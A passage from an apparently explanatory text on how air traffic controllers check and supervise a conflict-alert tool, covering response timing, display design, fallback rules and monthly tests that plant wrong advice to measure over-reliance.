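| Repeat it if the pilot mishears | 10 |
| Pilot begins the manoeuvre | 15 |
| Aircraft climbs 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute | 40 |
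| Total | 135 |

The controller has to start speaking at least 75 seconds before the loss of separation. If the alert comes 180 seconds ahead, she has 105 seconds to find the aircraft and check the advice. Even in a slow case, that leaves a margin of 45 seconds. An earlier alert would give her more time, but predictions are less accurate further ahead, so she would also have more false alerts to check.

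Two alerts at once leave the controller less time to spare. If each check takes the usual 30 seconds, she is ready to speak to the second pair of aircraft after 90 seconds. If one check takes 50 seconds, she is ready after 110, which is 5 seconds too late. A second alert therefore goes to the planning controller beside her, who has her own screen. If overlaps become frequent, traffic managers send fewer aircraft into the sector.

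The screen first shows the two aircraft, how close they will come and how many seconds remain before the controller has to speak. The recommendation appears 10 seconds later, so she has already looked at the traffic. If fewer than 60 seconds remain, it appears immediately. The screen shows the recommendation together with any other aircraft near the new path and the instructions the tool based its prediction on.

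The tool also has to alert users when it has lost data or found no solution, because otherwise an empty screen would look the same as a safe one. Barshi, writing about people who supervise automation, cites Dekker and Woods's description of machines that are "strong, silent, and wrong". He argues that designers can't rule out errors but can at least keep them from being silent.

The check consists of three comparisons. The controller compares the tool's flight data with the instructions she has given the pilots. She also compares the new path with the positions of other aircraft on her radar, and with the weather and closed airspace on a separate display. She refuses the advice if any comparison fails. Accepting and refusing each take one click, and any explanation comes later, when traffic is quiet.

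If the controller can't finish the check in time, she refuses a climb or shortcut that would only save time or fuel, because the aircraft is already safely separated where it is. If two aircraft are already in conflict, doing nothing is unsafe, so she uses a free level that she confirmed earlier from markings the tool shows during normal work. If she has no such level, she follows the recommendation, provided that trials have shown the tool to be more accurate than a controller with a few seconds to look. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, she stops using the tool for that aircraft and gives it no further instructions to turn, climb or descend until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

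Each month the centre compares five measures with their values when the tool entered service:

| Measure | What the centre does if it worsens |
|---|---|
| Alerts that left less than 60 seconds to find the aircraft and check | Above 1 in 100, reduces traffic or adds staff |
| Planted wrong advice that controllers accept at a busy pace | Above the starting value by 10 points, switches off recommendations and keeps alerts |
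| Right advice that they refuse in the same sessions | Reviews the display and the training |
| The tool's own errors, from replays of the month's traffic | Repairs the tool and repeats the trials |
| Controllers' results on similar traffic without the tool | Schedules more practice by hand |

With 60 controllers and five planted errors each, the centre gets 300 results a month, about enough to detect a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 30%. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, each controller has to review 50 cases. At a minute per case, that takes 50 staff hours a month, which a centre that already depends on overtime will be tempted to cut. Errors are much more common in these sessions than on a live screen, so controllers will probably catch a larger share of them than they would at work. The centre should therefore treat the results as a best case.
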